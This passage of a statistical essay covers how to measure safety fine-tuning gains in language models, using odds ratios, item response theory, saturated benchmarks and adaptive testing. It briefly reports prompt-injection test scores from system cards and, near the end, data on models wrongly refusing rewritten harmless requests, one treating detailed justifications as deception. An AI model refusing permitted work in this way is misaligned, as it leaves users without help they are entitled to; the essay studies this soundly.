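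Xiao and colleagues objected that this analysis mixed trials of different treatments, which could hide a relationship within each treatment. They examined 40,243 meta-analyses, each combining trials on one question. In nearly half of them, the correlation between the odds ratio and the baseline risk (the risk without treatment) was above 0.5 or below −0.5, and most of the correlations were negative. Some of this must be due to chance, because many meta-analyses contain only a few trials, and a control group that happens to fare badly both raises the measured baseline risk and lowers the odds ratio.

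*Odds Ratios are far from "portable"*, a follow-up by Xiao, Chu and colleagues (2021), called the mathematical argument circular because Doi and colleagues had held the odds ratio fixed and then observed that the risk ratio varied. Holding the risk ratio fixed makes the odds ratio vary instead. If training halves every model's failures, the odds ratio is 2.1 for a model that starts with 10% failures and 11 for a model that starts with 90%. In 20,198 meta-analyses, Xiao, Chu and colleagues found that the more stable measure varied from case to case and that neither carried over universally.

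Doi and colleagues stood by their view in *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* (2022). *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) repeats one of their arguments, that a common risk ratio can't hold across widely varying baselines because risks can't exceed 100%. This is a good objection to using ratios of safe-response rates. Model C's safe rate rose by a factor of 2.29, which would be impossible for a model that starts above 44%. The objection is weak against using ratios of failure rates when training reduces failures, since any failure rate can be halved.

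Colnet and colleagues favour the raw difference. To forecast an average effect in a new population, a researcher must adjust for how that population differs from the original one. Colnet and colleagues argue that the raw difference requires adjustment only for characteristics that change the treatment's effect, while other measures generally also require adjustment for characteristics that merely predict the outcome. With yes-or-no outcomes, however, they find that the raw difference separates the effect from the baseline only for some baseline risks.

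### Choosing by mechanism

Huitfeldt and colleagues suggest choosing the scale based on how the treatment works. Penicillin can prevent rheumatic fever in patients whose throat infection comes from a susceptible strain of bacteria. If such strains cause 60% of infections in every group of patients, penicillin prevents 60% of fever cases in each group, whether the fever is common or rare, so the risk ratio is constant. This requires that penicillin never causes the fever, and that having a susceptible strain is unrelated to a patient's risk without treatment.

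Harmful effects need a different measure. Penicillin can trigger a severe allergic reaction in susceptible people, which adds cases among those who would otherwise have had none. Colnet and colleagues compare this kind of effect to Russian roulette. One bullet in six chambers kills one in six of the people who would otherwise have survived, however many would have died anyway, so the constant quantity is the proportion of those people who still survive. In 1958, the physician and statistician Mindel Sheps had already recommended counting the dead when a treatment lowers the risk and the living when it raises it. According to *Mindel C. Sheps* (2022), researchers in fields from entomology to computer science have since rediscovered the underlying ideas independently.

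The choice of scale can make a large difference to a forecast. Suppose fine-tuning on an unrelated task raises one model's failure rate from 2% to 4%, and a developer wants to forecast its effect on a model that starts at 30%. If failures double, the second model will end at 60%. If the same proportion of safe answers stays safe as in the first model, it will end at about 31%.

Huitfeldt and colleagues prove that having the same mix of people who respond and don't respond to a treatment can't by itself make the odds ratio equal in two groups, unless the treatment does nothing or the groups already have the same risks. But not every treatment has an all-or-nothing effect on each person. In *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009) start from S-shaped dose-response curves and conclude that patients at moderate risk benefit most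 in absolute terms, as models near the middle of the logistic curve do.

Alignment fine-tuning might teach a model to recognise certain kinds of harmful request, such as those disguised in a particular way. If these kinds account for the same share of failures in every model, failures will fall by the same proportion in each. Fine-tuning might instead make a model somewhat more cautious about everything, which is closer to an equal shift in logits.

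The two accounts lead to different predictions for prompts on which a model nearly always fails. Suppose a model answers a prompt unsafely 99% of the time. If training halves the failure rate on every prompt, the rate falls to about 50%. If training multiplies the odds of a safe answer by 2.67, the rate falls only to about 97%. For a prompt with a 10% failure rate, the predictions are 5% and 4%. A researcher who samples many answers to each prompt could therefore learn more about the mechanism from the prompts on which models nearly always fail.

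### Forecasting on one scale and deciding on another

Someone who needs to know how many failures training will prevent can estimate the number without assuming that the raw gain is the same at every baseline. Doi and colleagues recommend taking the odds ratio from a trial, applying it to the patient's baseline risk, and reporting the resulting raw difference. The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide for medical reviews, recommends the same procedure with the risk ratio. Both use the relative measure to predict the raw difference, which then informs the decision.

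The baseline must then be right. *Transportability methods for failure-time outcomes under assumptions for relative effect measures* (2026) describes two methods for applying the results of a screening trial to a wider population. One assumed that people with the same measured characteristics face the same risks in the trial and the wider population, and it underestimated six-year mortality by about 7%. The other carried over only the risk ratio and took the baseline risk from the wider population. The two methods gave similar risk ratios, so the choice between them mainly affected the absolute numbers. *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026) explains that no choice of measure avoids this problem, because the choice only changes how much of the variation between populations counts as baseline risk and how much as treatment effect.

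For fine-tuning studies, the simplest safeguard is to publish the safe rates before and after training, with the number of items, since readers can calculate all four measures from these. They can't recover the rates from a percentage fall alone. With enough data, researchers can also plot the final rate against the starting rate, as Christman and colleagues do for physics students. Their curve lets a teacher predict how a course would perform with better or worse prepared students, without assuming that any of the four measures is constant. Researchers could plot the multilingual HarmBench results the same way for each model, with one point per language. The curve would show whether training removed the same share of failures in languages where the model was often unsafe as in languages where it rarely was, although it might not hold for another model.

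## How does item response theory separate item difficulty from a model's tendency?

The odds ratio for a whole test depends partly on the test's mix of easy and hard items, even when fine-tuning has the same effect on every item. *Item response theory* (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams and questionnaires, avoids this problem by predicting each response separately. It gives every model a number for its latent tendency θ, which most papers call "ability", and every item a number for its difficulty.

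### The Rasch model

The simplest version is the *one-parameter* or *Rasch* model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. A model with tendency θ gives the safe response to an item of difficulty b with probability

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

This is the earlier S-shaped curve, shifted by the item's difficulty. When θ equals b, P is 50%, so an item's difficulty is the tendency at which a model responds safely half the time. A model one unit above the item's difficulty responds safely 73% of the time, and a model one unit below it 27%. A cleverly disguised harmful request will usually have a high b and a blunt one a low b. (Some papers reverse the sign of b and call it easiness.)

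In logits, the formula is just ln(P/(1 − P)) = θ − b. If fine-tuning moves a model from θ₀ to θ₁, its log-odds on any item change by

(θ₁ − b) − (θ₀ − b) = θ₁ − θ₀.

In the Rasch model, item difficulty cancels when we compare a model's odds of a safe response to the same item before and after training. Training therefore multiplies those odds by the same factor on every item, and a tester can estimate that factor from easy or hard items. Rasch called this property *specific objectivity*.

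The Rasch model also justifies counting safe responses. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of its textbook, proves that under this model the total number of safe responses contains all the information the responses give about θ, so it doesn't matter which items the tested model failed. No other model in which P depends only on θ − b has this property.

When several models answer the same items, θ ranks them in the same order as their safe rates and changes only the distances between them, so it doesn't help in picking the safest model. But comparing the models' gains means comparing those distances, and *Practical implications of sum scores being psychometrics' greatest accomplishment* points out that rank order is not always enough for studying change over time.

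### A test with three items

Take a test with three items, of difficulty −2, 0 and 2. The expected safe rate is the average of the three probabilities:

| θ | Item with b = −2 | Item with b = 0 | Item with b = 2 | Expected safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 50.0% | 11.9% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 95.3% | 73.1% | 26.9% | 65.1% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 95.3% | 73.1% | 89.2% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 98.2% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

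Suppose training raises θ by one unit in two models, from 0 to 1 in the first and from 3 to 4 in the second. The average safe rate rises by 15.1 percentage points for the first model but only 6.1 for the second. Taking the logit of these averages still gives unequal changes, 0.62 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, so the second model now seems to have responded more strongly.

When θ rises by 1, the logit of the average rises by less than 1, because the average of three S-shaped curves centred at different points is flatter than any one of them. The shortfall approaches zero at very high θ, where an item of difficulty b has a failure rate close to e^(−(θ − b)). A rise of 1 in θ then divides each failure rate, and therefore their average, by about 2.72.

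A few very hard items can make the shortfall much larger near the ceiling. On a test with 98 items of difficulty 0 and two of difficulty 8, a model that moves from θ = 5 to 6 goes from 97.4% to 98.0% safe, and the logit of its average rises by only 0.25. A few prompts that nearly always get an unsafe answer could partly explain why Apertus-v1.5 gained so much less in logits than the other models in Neuwinger and colleagues' study.

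A harder test can also reverse which model gains more points, as it did for Models A and B. If all three items were 4 units harder, the two raw gains would swap, to 6.1 points for the first model and 15.1 for the second. Embretson showed this more generally in *Item Response Theory Models and Spurious Interaction Effects in Factorial ANOVA Designs*. She started with effects that had no interaction in θ and calculated the total scores that an item response model predicts. These scores often showed an interaction, and the difficulty of the test determined its direction and size.

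### Discrimination and guessing

The *two-parameter* model allows items to differ in how sharply they separate safer models from less safe ones:

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

The *discrimination* a controls the steepness of the curve, whose slope at θ = b is a/4. Increasing θ by 1 raises the log-odds of a safe response by 2 on an item with a = 2, but by only 0.5 on one with a = 0.5.

If a is negative, safer models fail the item more often, which may mean the item is faulty. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a check of nine capability benchmarks for items whose results correlated poorly or negatively with the rest. Of the 50 most suspicious items on a benchmark, experts confirmed up to 42 as invalid, for reasons such as a wrong answer key.

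*Some Latent Trait Models* (Birnbaum, 1968) shows that under the two-parameter model, the best summary of a model's responses is a count of its safe responses, each weighted by its item's discrimination. Two models with the same safe rate can therefore have different values of θ. In one of Birnbaum's examples, two items have a discrimination of 100 and two have a discrimination of 1, so the last two matter little except to separate models that tie on the first two.

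Birnbaum also gave evidence that real items differ in discrimination, using results from 3,805 people on five language tests. The correlations between individual items and the total score averaged about 0.5. Even without the top and bottom 5% of items, they ranged from 0.31 to 0.67, a much wider range than chance would produce.

The evidence that items differ in discrimination is less clear for language models. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) fitted several item response models to the answers of 172 language models on 22 datasets. The two-parameter model predicted held-out answers no better than the Rasch model. They suspect that 172 language models were too few to estimate the extra parameters well, so the items may still differ in discrimination.

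A *three-parameter* model adds a lower limit c:

P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

On a multiple-choice test with four options, c might be about 0.25, because a student who knows nothing can still guess. A safety test could also need a lower limit if a poor model sometimes writes harmless nonsense that the judge marks as safe. An upper limit below 1 could account for a judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in a hundred.

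### Estimating models and items together

Testers know neither θ nor b in advance. They have only the table of responses, and they look for the values of θ and b that make this table most probable. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Learning* derives the procedure for the Rasch model. The logarithm of the table's probability is

ℓ = Σ [y(θ − b) − ln(1 + e^(θ − b))],

where y is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, and the sum covers every pair of model and item. The slope of ℓ with respect to one model's θ is Σ(y − P), which is the number of safe responses the model gave minus the number predicted. If the model did better than predicted, the algorithm raises its θ. If an item got more safe responses than predicted, the algorithm lowers its b. It repeats these steps until the totals match.

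If the three items above have known difficulties, a model with two safe responses gets a θ estimate of 1.11 and a model with one gets −1.11. A model with three safe responses gets no finite estimate, because the predicted total is below three for every finite θ.

One remedy is to assume in advance that θ follows a normal distribution centred on zero, which pulls extreme estimates towards zero. But the estimate then depends on the assumed standard deviation. Suppose a test has 100 items at each of the three difficulties, and a model responds safely to all 300. Its most probable θ is 5.1 if the assumed standard deviation is 1, and 6.3 if it is 2. This choice could change the estimated gain by more than one unit for a model that training brought to a perfect score.

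Estimating all the values at once also biases the difficulties on short tests. Adding items removes this bias, but adding models does not, because each new model adds another unknown θ. Stanford AIMS Lab considers the bias small for tests with more than 100 items. The usual alternative is *marginal* estimation, which averages over an assumed distribution of θ while estimating the item parameters. Neither method makes up for having only a handful of models.

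### Zero, unit and shared items

Adding 5 to every θ and every b leaves all the probabilities unchanged, since they depend only on θ − b. The data therefore cannot determine where zero is, and the analyst has to choose, for example by setting the average θ to zero. A model with θ = 0 is then average among the models in that study, which could mean very safe or very unsafe.

In the two-parameter model, the unit is arbitrary as well, because doubling every θ and b while halving every a doesn't change the probabilities. Analysts often choose the unit so that θ has a standard deviation of 1 across the models in the study. A gain of 0.5 then means half a standard deviation among those models. In a study with a more varied set of models, the same change in behaviour would produce a smaller number.

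To compare a model before and after fine-tuning, the analyst needs both versions on one scale. The simplest way is to run both on the same items, enter them as two rows of the table, and estimate a single difficulty for each item that applies to both versions. The difference between the two values of θ then doesn't depend on where the scale's zero is set.

Analysts can link two tests that share only some items by comparing the difficulties of those items. Suppose a shared prompt has a difficulty of 1.5 in one study and −0.5 in another. Under the Rasch model, adding 2 converts values from the second study to the first study's scale, so a model with a tendency of 0.8 in the second study would be at 2.8 in the first. Analysts average this shift over many shared items because each difficulty is an estimate. With the two-parameter model, they also need to convert the unit, which they can do by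 comparing the spread of the shared difficulties in each study.

If two tests share neither items nor models, their scores can't show whether a model is safer or its test was easier. Shared items can also give misleading results if their difficulties have changed since they were first estimated, a problem that Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion* calls item parameter drift.

In *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used a safety benchmark to place four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on one scale. The estimated θ rose from −0.63 in January 2023 to 0.79 in March and 0.99 in June, then fell to 0.02 with the November update. If the Rasch model holds, the November update cut the odds of a safe response by 62% on every item, whatever its difficulty.

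### Information and standard error

How precisely a test measures θ depends on whether its items suit the model. For a single response under the two-parameter model, the log-likelihood is

ℓ(θ) = y·a(θ − b) − ln(1 + e^(a(θ − b))).

Differentiating once with respect to θ gives a(y − P), and differentiating again gives −a²P(1 − P). The second derivative measures how sharply the likelihood curves, and a sharp peak leaves little doubt about θ. With its sign reversed, it is the item's *information*:

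I(θ) = a²P(1 − P).

An item gives the most information at P = 50%, where its difficulty equals the model's θ. Information also rises with the square of the discrimination, so an item with a = 2 gives four times as much information at that point as an item with a = 1. According to *The Information Function*, an online guide, a test's total information is the sum of the information from all its items, and the standard error of θ is 1/√(total information).

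The table below applies this to the 300-item test, with 100 items each at difficulties −2, 0 and 2, all with a = 1.

| θ | Expected safe rate | Total information | Standard error of θ | Standard error of the safe rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 46.0 | 0.15 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 65.1% | 43.8 | 0.15 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 89.2% | 24.8 | 0.20 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 95.3% | 12.5 | 0.28 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 99.3% | 2.0 | 0.70 | 0.5 |

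The last two columns move in opposite directions. Near the ceiling, the test measures the safe rate more precisely but θ less precisely, because the curve is flat there. A small margin of error on a safe rate of 99% therefore doesn't mean that the test can detect changes in the model's tendency. dexterities' *Test and item information functions in dexter* (2018) explains that older test theory doesn't capture this because it uses one standard error for all scores in a population.

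When every item is much too easy or much too hard for a model, P is close to 1 or 0 on all of them, the total information approaches zero, and the standard error grows without limit. A tester can compensate by adding items of the same kind, but would need about 6,700 items instead of 300 to measure a model at θ = 6 as precisely as this test measures one at θ = 0.

When a model moves from θ = 3 to 4, harder items measure the change more efficiently. The standard error of the change is 0.35 on this test, but it would be 0.17 on a test with 300 items of difficulty 3.5. *Adaptive* tests use the same principle, choosing each new item to be informative at the current estimate of θ. On AIR-Bench, a safety test with 4,985 items, Truong, Goodman and colleagues report that about 31 items chosen this way reached a reliability of 95%, while 50 random items did not.

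### What the model assumes

These formulas assume that one quantity, θ, accounts for all systematic differences between models. If fine-tuning makes a model refuse more questions about weapons but doesn't change how much it flatters users, a single θ will describe neither behavior well.

They also assume *local independence*, which means that for a model with a given θ, one response does not help to predict another. Safety tests can easily violate this assumption by including several versions of the same request. Suppose a 300-item test consists of 100 requests in three wordings each, and a model always treats the three wordings alike. The test then has only a third of the information that the formula gives, and the true standard error is about 1.7 times the calculated one.

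Finally, each item must have the same difficulty and discrimination for every model. If two models have the same θ but different chances of a safe response to an item, the item shows *differential item functioning*. Truong, Goodman and colleagues expect this to be a particular problem for language models, which differ from one another in architecture and training data far more than typical exam candidates do. They exclude safety evaluation from their framework because the "correct" response to a safety item depends on context and values.

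Fine-tuning can cause differential item functioning. If the training examples resemble some of the test items, those items may become much easier while the rest hardly change. A tester with enough models can check for this by estimating item difficulties separately for the starting models and the fine-tuned ones. Under the Rasch model, the two sets of difficulties should differ only by a constant, apart from noise.

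According to *A New Item Response Theory Modeling Approach*, most earlier research had "uncritically assumed" that a test measures a single quantity and that its items are locally independent. Specific objectivity holds only to the extent that these assumptions do, so fitting a Rasch model to a safety test does not by itself remove the influence of the chosen items.

### Does θ have equal units?

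To say that one model moved further than another, a researcher needs an *interval scale*, on which equal differences represent the same amount of change anywhere on the scale. Celsius is the standard example. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, but the gap from 10° to 20° equals the gap from 20° to 30°. An interval scale allows only changes of zero and unit, while a ranking allows any rescaling that preserves order.

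Physicists can establish equal units of length by laying rods end to end, but nobody can lay two models' tendencies end to end. In 1964, Luce and Tukey published another approach, called *additive conjoint measurement*, which uses only the order of the results. Imagine three models with these safe rates on three prompts, estimated by running each prompt many times:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
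|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 65% | 60% | 52% |
| Model Y | 55% | 52% | 50% |
| Model Z | 54% | 45% | 40% |

The models come in the same order on every prompt, so the ranking is sound. Suppose that each rate depends only on the model's tendency minus the prompt's difficulty. X does better on Prompt 2 (60%) than Y does on Prompt 1 (55%), so the gap in tendency between X and Y must be larger than the gap in difficulty between Prompts 1 and 2. Y does better on Prompt 3 (50%) than Z does on Prompt 2 (45%), so the gap between Y and Z must be larger than the gap between Prompts 2 and 3. The gap between X and Z must then be larger than the gap between Prompts 1 and 3, which means X should do better on Prompt 3 than Z does on Prompt 1. But X scores 52% and Z scores 54%. No choice of tendencies, difficulties and rising curve can reproduce this table, so these prompts do not measure the models on an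 interval scale.

This condition is called *double cancellation*. It is hard to check with people, who remember a question the second time they see it. A language model can answer the same prompt hundreds of times without remembering earlier attempts, so Stanford AIMS Lab argues that researchers can test for an interval scale instead of assuming one. It adds that the estimated rates contain noise, that an analyst can nearly always get a pass by deleting enough items, and that a pass does not show what the scale measures. A test of only harmful requests could pass because it measures a general reluctance to answer anything.

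The two-parameter model fails double cancellation whenever items differ in discrimination, because each item then converts differences in θ into log-odds at its own rate. Supporters of the Rasch model see this as a reason to reject the more flexible models. *How Interaction Denies Objectivity* argues that discrimination and guessing parameters make objective comparison impossible. Others reply that discarding items until the Rasch model fits wastes information, and that a two-parameter θ is good enough for ranking.

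In 2008, the psychologists Joel Michell and Andrew Kyngdon rejected the argument even for the Rasch model. They objected that conjoint measurement is about a fixed order, while the Rasch model is about probabilities, so a good fit does not show that the underlying attribute has equal units.

The scale is partly a matter of convention. Lord (1974), in *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, found in six sets of test data that harder items tended to have higher discrimination, and removed the pattern by transforming the θ scale. Birnbaum explained that an analyst may give one item's curve any rising shape, because this choice simply defines the scale. Once that curve is fixed, the data can contradict the shapes the analyst assumes for all the other items' curves.

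Birnbaum also rewrote the Rasch model in terms of θ* = e^θ and b* = e^b, which gives

P = θ*/(θ* + b*).

This version predicts exactly the same responses, so no data could favour either scale. But the model that went from θ = 0 to 1 now gains 1.7 units, and the one that went from 3 to 4 gains 34.5, about twenty times as much. The original scale is convenient because the effect of training adds to θ, whereas on the new scale it multiplies θ*, but this does not prove that the two models changed equally inside. Equal shifts in θ under the Rasch model mean that training multiplied the odds of a safe response to each item by the same factor in both models, which other researchers can check.

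## What can a test show when nearly every answer is already safe?

Odds and latent tendencies have no upper limit, but testers have to estimate them from failures, and the newest models seldom fail the standard safety tests. For example, OpenAI tests for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that on one of these tests GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of the attacks, GPT-5.2 resisted 97.1%, GPT-5.4 resisted 99.8% and GPT-5.5 resisted 100%. When OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two months later, it had dropped the test as saturated, and the new model scored 99.99% on another. OpenAI had already written when it released GPT-5 that its standard set of disallowed requests "no longer provides a useful signal of incremental changes".

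Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 responded harmlessly to 99.64% of clearly harmful requests, compared with 99.69% for Claude Opus 4.5. The company called this test saturated but kept it, because it can still show that a new model is less safe. The score can rise by at most 0.4 points, but a fall to 95% would be obvious.

### How many prompts it takes to detect a gain

Suppose fine-tuning multiplies a model's odds of a safe response by 2.5, and a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level. If the tester runs n independent prompts before training and another n after it, the usual approximation is

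n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ and p₁ are the safe rates before and after, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

| Safe rate before | Safe rate after | Prompts per run | Expected failures before | Expected failures after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71.4% | 78 | 39 | 22 |
| 90% | 95.7% | 311 | 31 | 13 |
| 99% | 99.6% | about 3,060 | 31 | 12 |
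| 99.9% | 99.96% | about 30,500 | 31 | 12 |

In every row, the tester needs to see 30 to 40 failures before training, but finding them takes far more prompts when nearly every answer is already safe. From Opus 4.6's starting rate of 99.64%, detecting the same change in odds would take about 8,500 independent prompts per run, more than Anthropic's 6,000 handwritten prompts.

Many models have no failures on a given test. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing none in n independent prompts is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives f ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. A model with no failures on 200 prompts could still have a failure rate of up to 1.5%, at 95% confidence. If the model was 95% safe before training, the logit of its safety rate rose by at least 1.2, but the data put no upper limit on the increase.

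### Does item response theory restore the differences?

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) report that estimates of θ can separate models whose safe rates cluster near 100%. They fitted a two-parameter item response model separately to each of six safety tests, using answers from 29 to 82 models per test. On Anthropic Red Team, which has 1,000 adversarial prompts written by people, 67 of 77 models had safe rates above 95%. Their estimated θ ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, and two models with safe rates of 95.7% and 99.9% could differ by nearly five units in θ.

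These two safe rates correspond to 43 failures and one failure. Chance would almost never produce such a gap, so the difference is real, but the raw scores already show it. The logits of the two rates are 3.1 and 6.9, a difference of 3.8, and calculating them requires no information about the items. θ is not measured in exactly the same units, but a simple change of scale evidently produces a spread similar in size to the spread in θ.

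An item response model adds information only if it matters *which* items a model failed. The two-parameter model weights items by how well they discriminate between models, so it can break ties in the safe rate. Ties must occur here because 67 models share at most 50 possible scores above 95%. However, the rank correlation between θ and the safe rate was at least 0.97 on every test, so θ seldom changed the order of the models by much.

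Another of the paper's experiments suggests that θ adds little information. Spagliardi and colleagues drew random subsets of items, ranked models by their results on each subset, and compared each ranking with the one from the full test. With 260 items from Anthropic Red Team, rankings by safe rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the full ranking, and rankings by θ had one of 0.91. The comparison somewhat favours safe rates because the full ranking also used them. Still, θ should have done better if it recovered much information that safe rates lose.

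The logit scale magnifies uncertainty as well as differences when safe rates are near 100%. For a model with one failure in 1,000 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 0.003% to 0.56%, which puts the logit of the safe rate between 5.2 and 10.6. A model with five failures in 1,000 is 1.6 logits lower, a seemingly large gap, but two equally safe models would split six failures at least this unevenly about 22% of the time.

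The assumed spread of θ also affects the highest estimates, as it did for the model with 300 safe responses out of 300. Spagliardi and colleagues assume a standard deviation of 1. If the relevant items have a discrimination of about 1, their estimation formula implies that a model at 6.06 should have about seven failures, but the model with the highest estimate had one. Assuming a standard deviation of 2, with the same item parameters, would raise this model's estimate to about 7.0 but would hardly change the estimate for the model with 43 failures.

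The spread in θ on this test therefore comes mostly from stretching the scale. A stretched scale is still useful for comparing gains, for the same reasons that logits are, but it doesn't reduce the number of prompts a tester needs.

### Harder items

If the newest models no longer fail a test, the obvious remedy is a harder one. OpenAI's second prompt-injection test used stronger attacks in largely the same format as the first. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the score rose by 0.2 points on the easier test and from 69.7% to 91.0% on the harder one, a large improvement that the easier test alone would not have shown.

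Harder prompts can be difficult to write. Anthropic generated 5,000 new harmful prompts for each of 14 policy areas and rewrote them to make the harmful intent less explicit. Opus 4.6 still scored 99.18% and Opus 4.5 scored 99.28%. On the English part of the original test, they had scored 99.11% and 99.48%, so the rewriting added very little difficulty. With 70,000 prompts, the 0.1-point difference between the models was statistically significant, but Anthropic's reviewers found no meaningful difference in safety.

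OpenAI instead builds its "Production Benchmarks" from difficult real conversations in which its existing models had not responded well. This reliably produces failures, but it also makes the earlier models look worse than they are. OpenAI warns that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. It also says low scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a separate set of attacks are to be expected because the attacks were designed to beat earlier models.

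This kind of selection can produce an apparent gain even when fine-tuning has no effect. For example, a model might respond unsafely to any prompt 5% of the time, at random. A researcher runs 1,000 prompts, keeps the 50 or so that the model failed, and fine-tunes the model in a way that changes nothing. The fine-tuned model will be safe on about 95% of the selected prompts, an apparent gain of 95 points. To avoid this, the researcher can run the starting model again on the selected prompts, or select them using other models.

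### Does a harder item test the same behaviour?

Anthropic wrote harder versions of its *harmless* requests by adding elaborate justifications or academic framing. For instance, a student might explain their thesis at length before asking an ordinary question about psychology. The table shows how often each model wrongly refused in English.

| Model | Original harmless requests | Rewritten harmless requests |
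|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.04% | 6.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.04% | 8.50% |

The rewritten test separates the models much better but reverses their order. Opus 4.6 refused most often on the original requests and least often on the rewritten ones. If one θ determined the chance of a correct response and every item's curve rose with θ, the models would rank in the same order on both tests, apart from noise. The rewritten test omitted questions about explosives, which Opus 4.6 treated cautiously. That may explain part of Opus 4.6's improvement, but not the two-hundredfold rise in Sonnet 4.5's refusals. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 tended to treat detailed justifications as possible attempts to deceive it, so the rewritten requests measured suspicion of such justifications as well as reluctance to discuss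 sensitive subjects.

Extending a test from single requests to whole conversations can also change what it measures. Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for five recent models tested without a *system prompt*, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. On single requests about suicide and self-harm, the models responded harmlessly 98.8% to 99.7% of the time. In longer conversations on the same subject, they behaved appropriately throughout in only 54% to 69% of cases. Claude Mythos 5 scored best on single requests and worst in conversations, but this reversal could be chance because the margins of error in conversations were as wide as 14 points.

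The conversations reveal effects that barely show on single requests. With the system prompt that Anthropic uses in its own app, Fable 5.1's score rose from 60% to 94% in conversations, but only from 99.3% to 100% on single requests. Doing well in conversations also takes more than refusing to provide dangerous information. Anthropic's reviewers criticised Fable 5.1 for sometimes acknowledging that self-harm can bring relief, even though the responses discouraged self-harm. Fine-tuning could improve this kind of judgement without changing how a model handles a direct request for a method, or the other way round.

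A useful check is to run a varied set of models on both the old and new items. If the models rank in a similar order wherever the old test can still separate them, the new items probably measure something close to the same behaviour. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rank in the same order on both of OpenAI's prompt-injection tests, so the tests pass this check for those models.

### Choosing items for each model

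A test may already contain hard items that a tester can use more efficiently. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) describes an adaptive method called Fluid Benchmarking. The tester first estimates each item's difficulty and discrimination from the answers of many existing models. A program then picks items for a new model one at a time, updating the estimate of the model's θ after each answer, until it has used a fixed number of items.

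Hofmann and colleagues tried Fluid Benchmarking on six language models at different stages of pretraining, using item parameters from 102 other models. They measured saturation by the rank correlation between a model's score and its stage of training, which is higher when scores rise more steadily. With 10 items per test, the correlation was 0.76 for Fluid Benchmarking and 0.48 for a competing selection method. With 460 items, it was 0.97 for Fluid Benchmarking and 0.88 for a different competitor. The tests covered knowledge and reasoning, and the study left out models with later training such as safety fine-tuning.

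Spagliardi and colleagues then applied Fluid Benchmarking to their six safety tests. They set aside ten models at a time, ranked them using a small number of items, and compared that ranking with the ranking by safe rate on the full test. The table shows the rank correlations, averaged over many random choices of the ten models. For every test except SafetyBench, the number of items shown is the smallest they tried at which the adaptive method reached a correlation of 0.90.

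| Test | Items in full test | Items used | Adaptive choice | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Adaptive choice clearly helped on the first three tests, although random choice caught up on AIR-Bench at about 50 items. On HarmBench, random choice did as well as adaptive choice. On SafetyBench, random choice did much better, reaching 0.90 with about 556 items, although adaptive choice was ahead with only about 20 items. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that adaptive choice should help most where items vary widely in discrimination, but this is only a rough guide. Discrimination varied least on SimpleSafety, where adaptive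 choice helped, and almost the most on SafetyBench, where it did badly.

These results are about saving money. The adaptive method had to reproduce the full test's ranking, so the results can't show that it detects differences the full test misses. It also can't select hard items if the test has none. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) estimated item difficulty on 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding from the answers of 12 models. Difficulty rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models had an ability (θ) well above 3.0. Under the Rasch model, an item of difficulty 1 gives 42% of its maximum information about a model at θ = 3, and under 3% about a model at θ = 6.

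An adaptive test will usually choose different items before and after fine-tuning, so the measured gain depends on the item parameters being right for both versions of the model. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that their parameters apply only to the set of models they tested, and fine-tuning may change which items are hard. They also describe how to select a fixed subset of informative items. On most tests where adaptive choice beat random choice, this method reached a correlation of 0.90 using 8% to 20% of the items. A fixed subset suits before-and-after comparisons better because both versions answer the same items.

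### Repeated attempts and ordinary conversations

Testers can also give a model many chances to fail on each prompt, which can magnify small differences in safety. OpenAI does this with automated attackers that adapt to the model's replies, and counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in every attempt. If attempts are independent and the model has the same probability p of being safe on each one, it stays safe through all n attempts with probability pⁿ. Over 100 attempts, that probability is 90% for a model that is 99.9% safe per attempt, but only 37% for one that is 99% safe.

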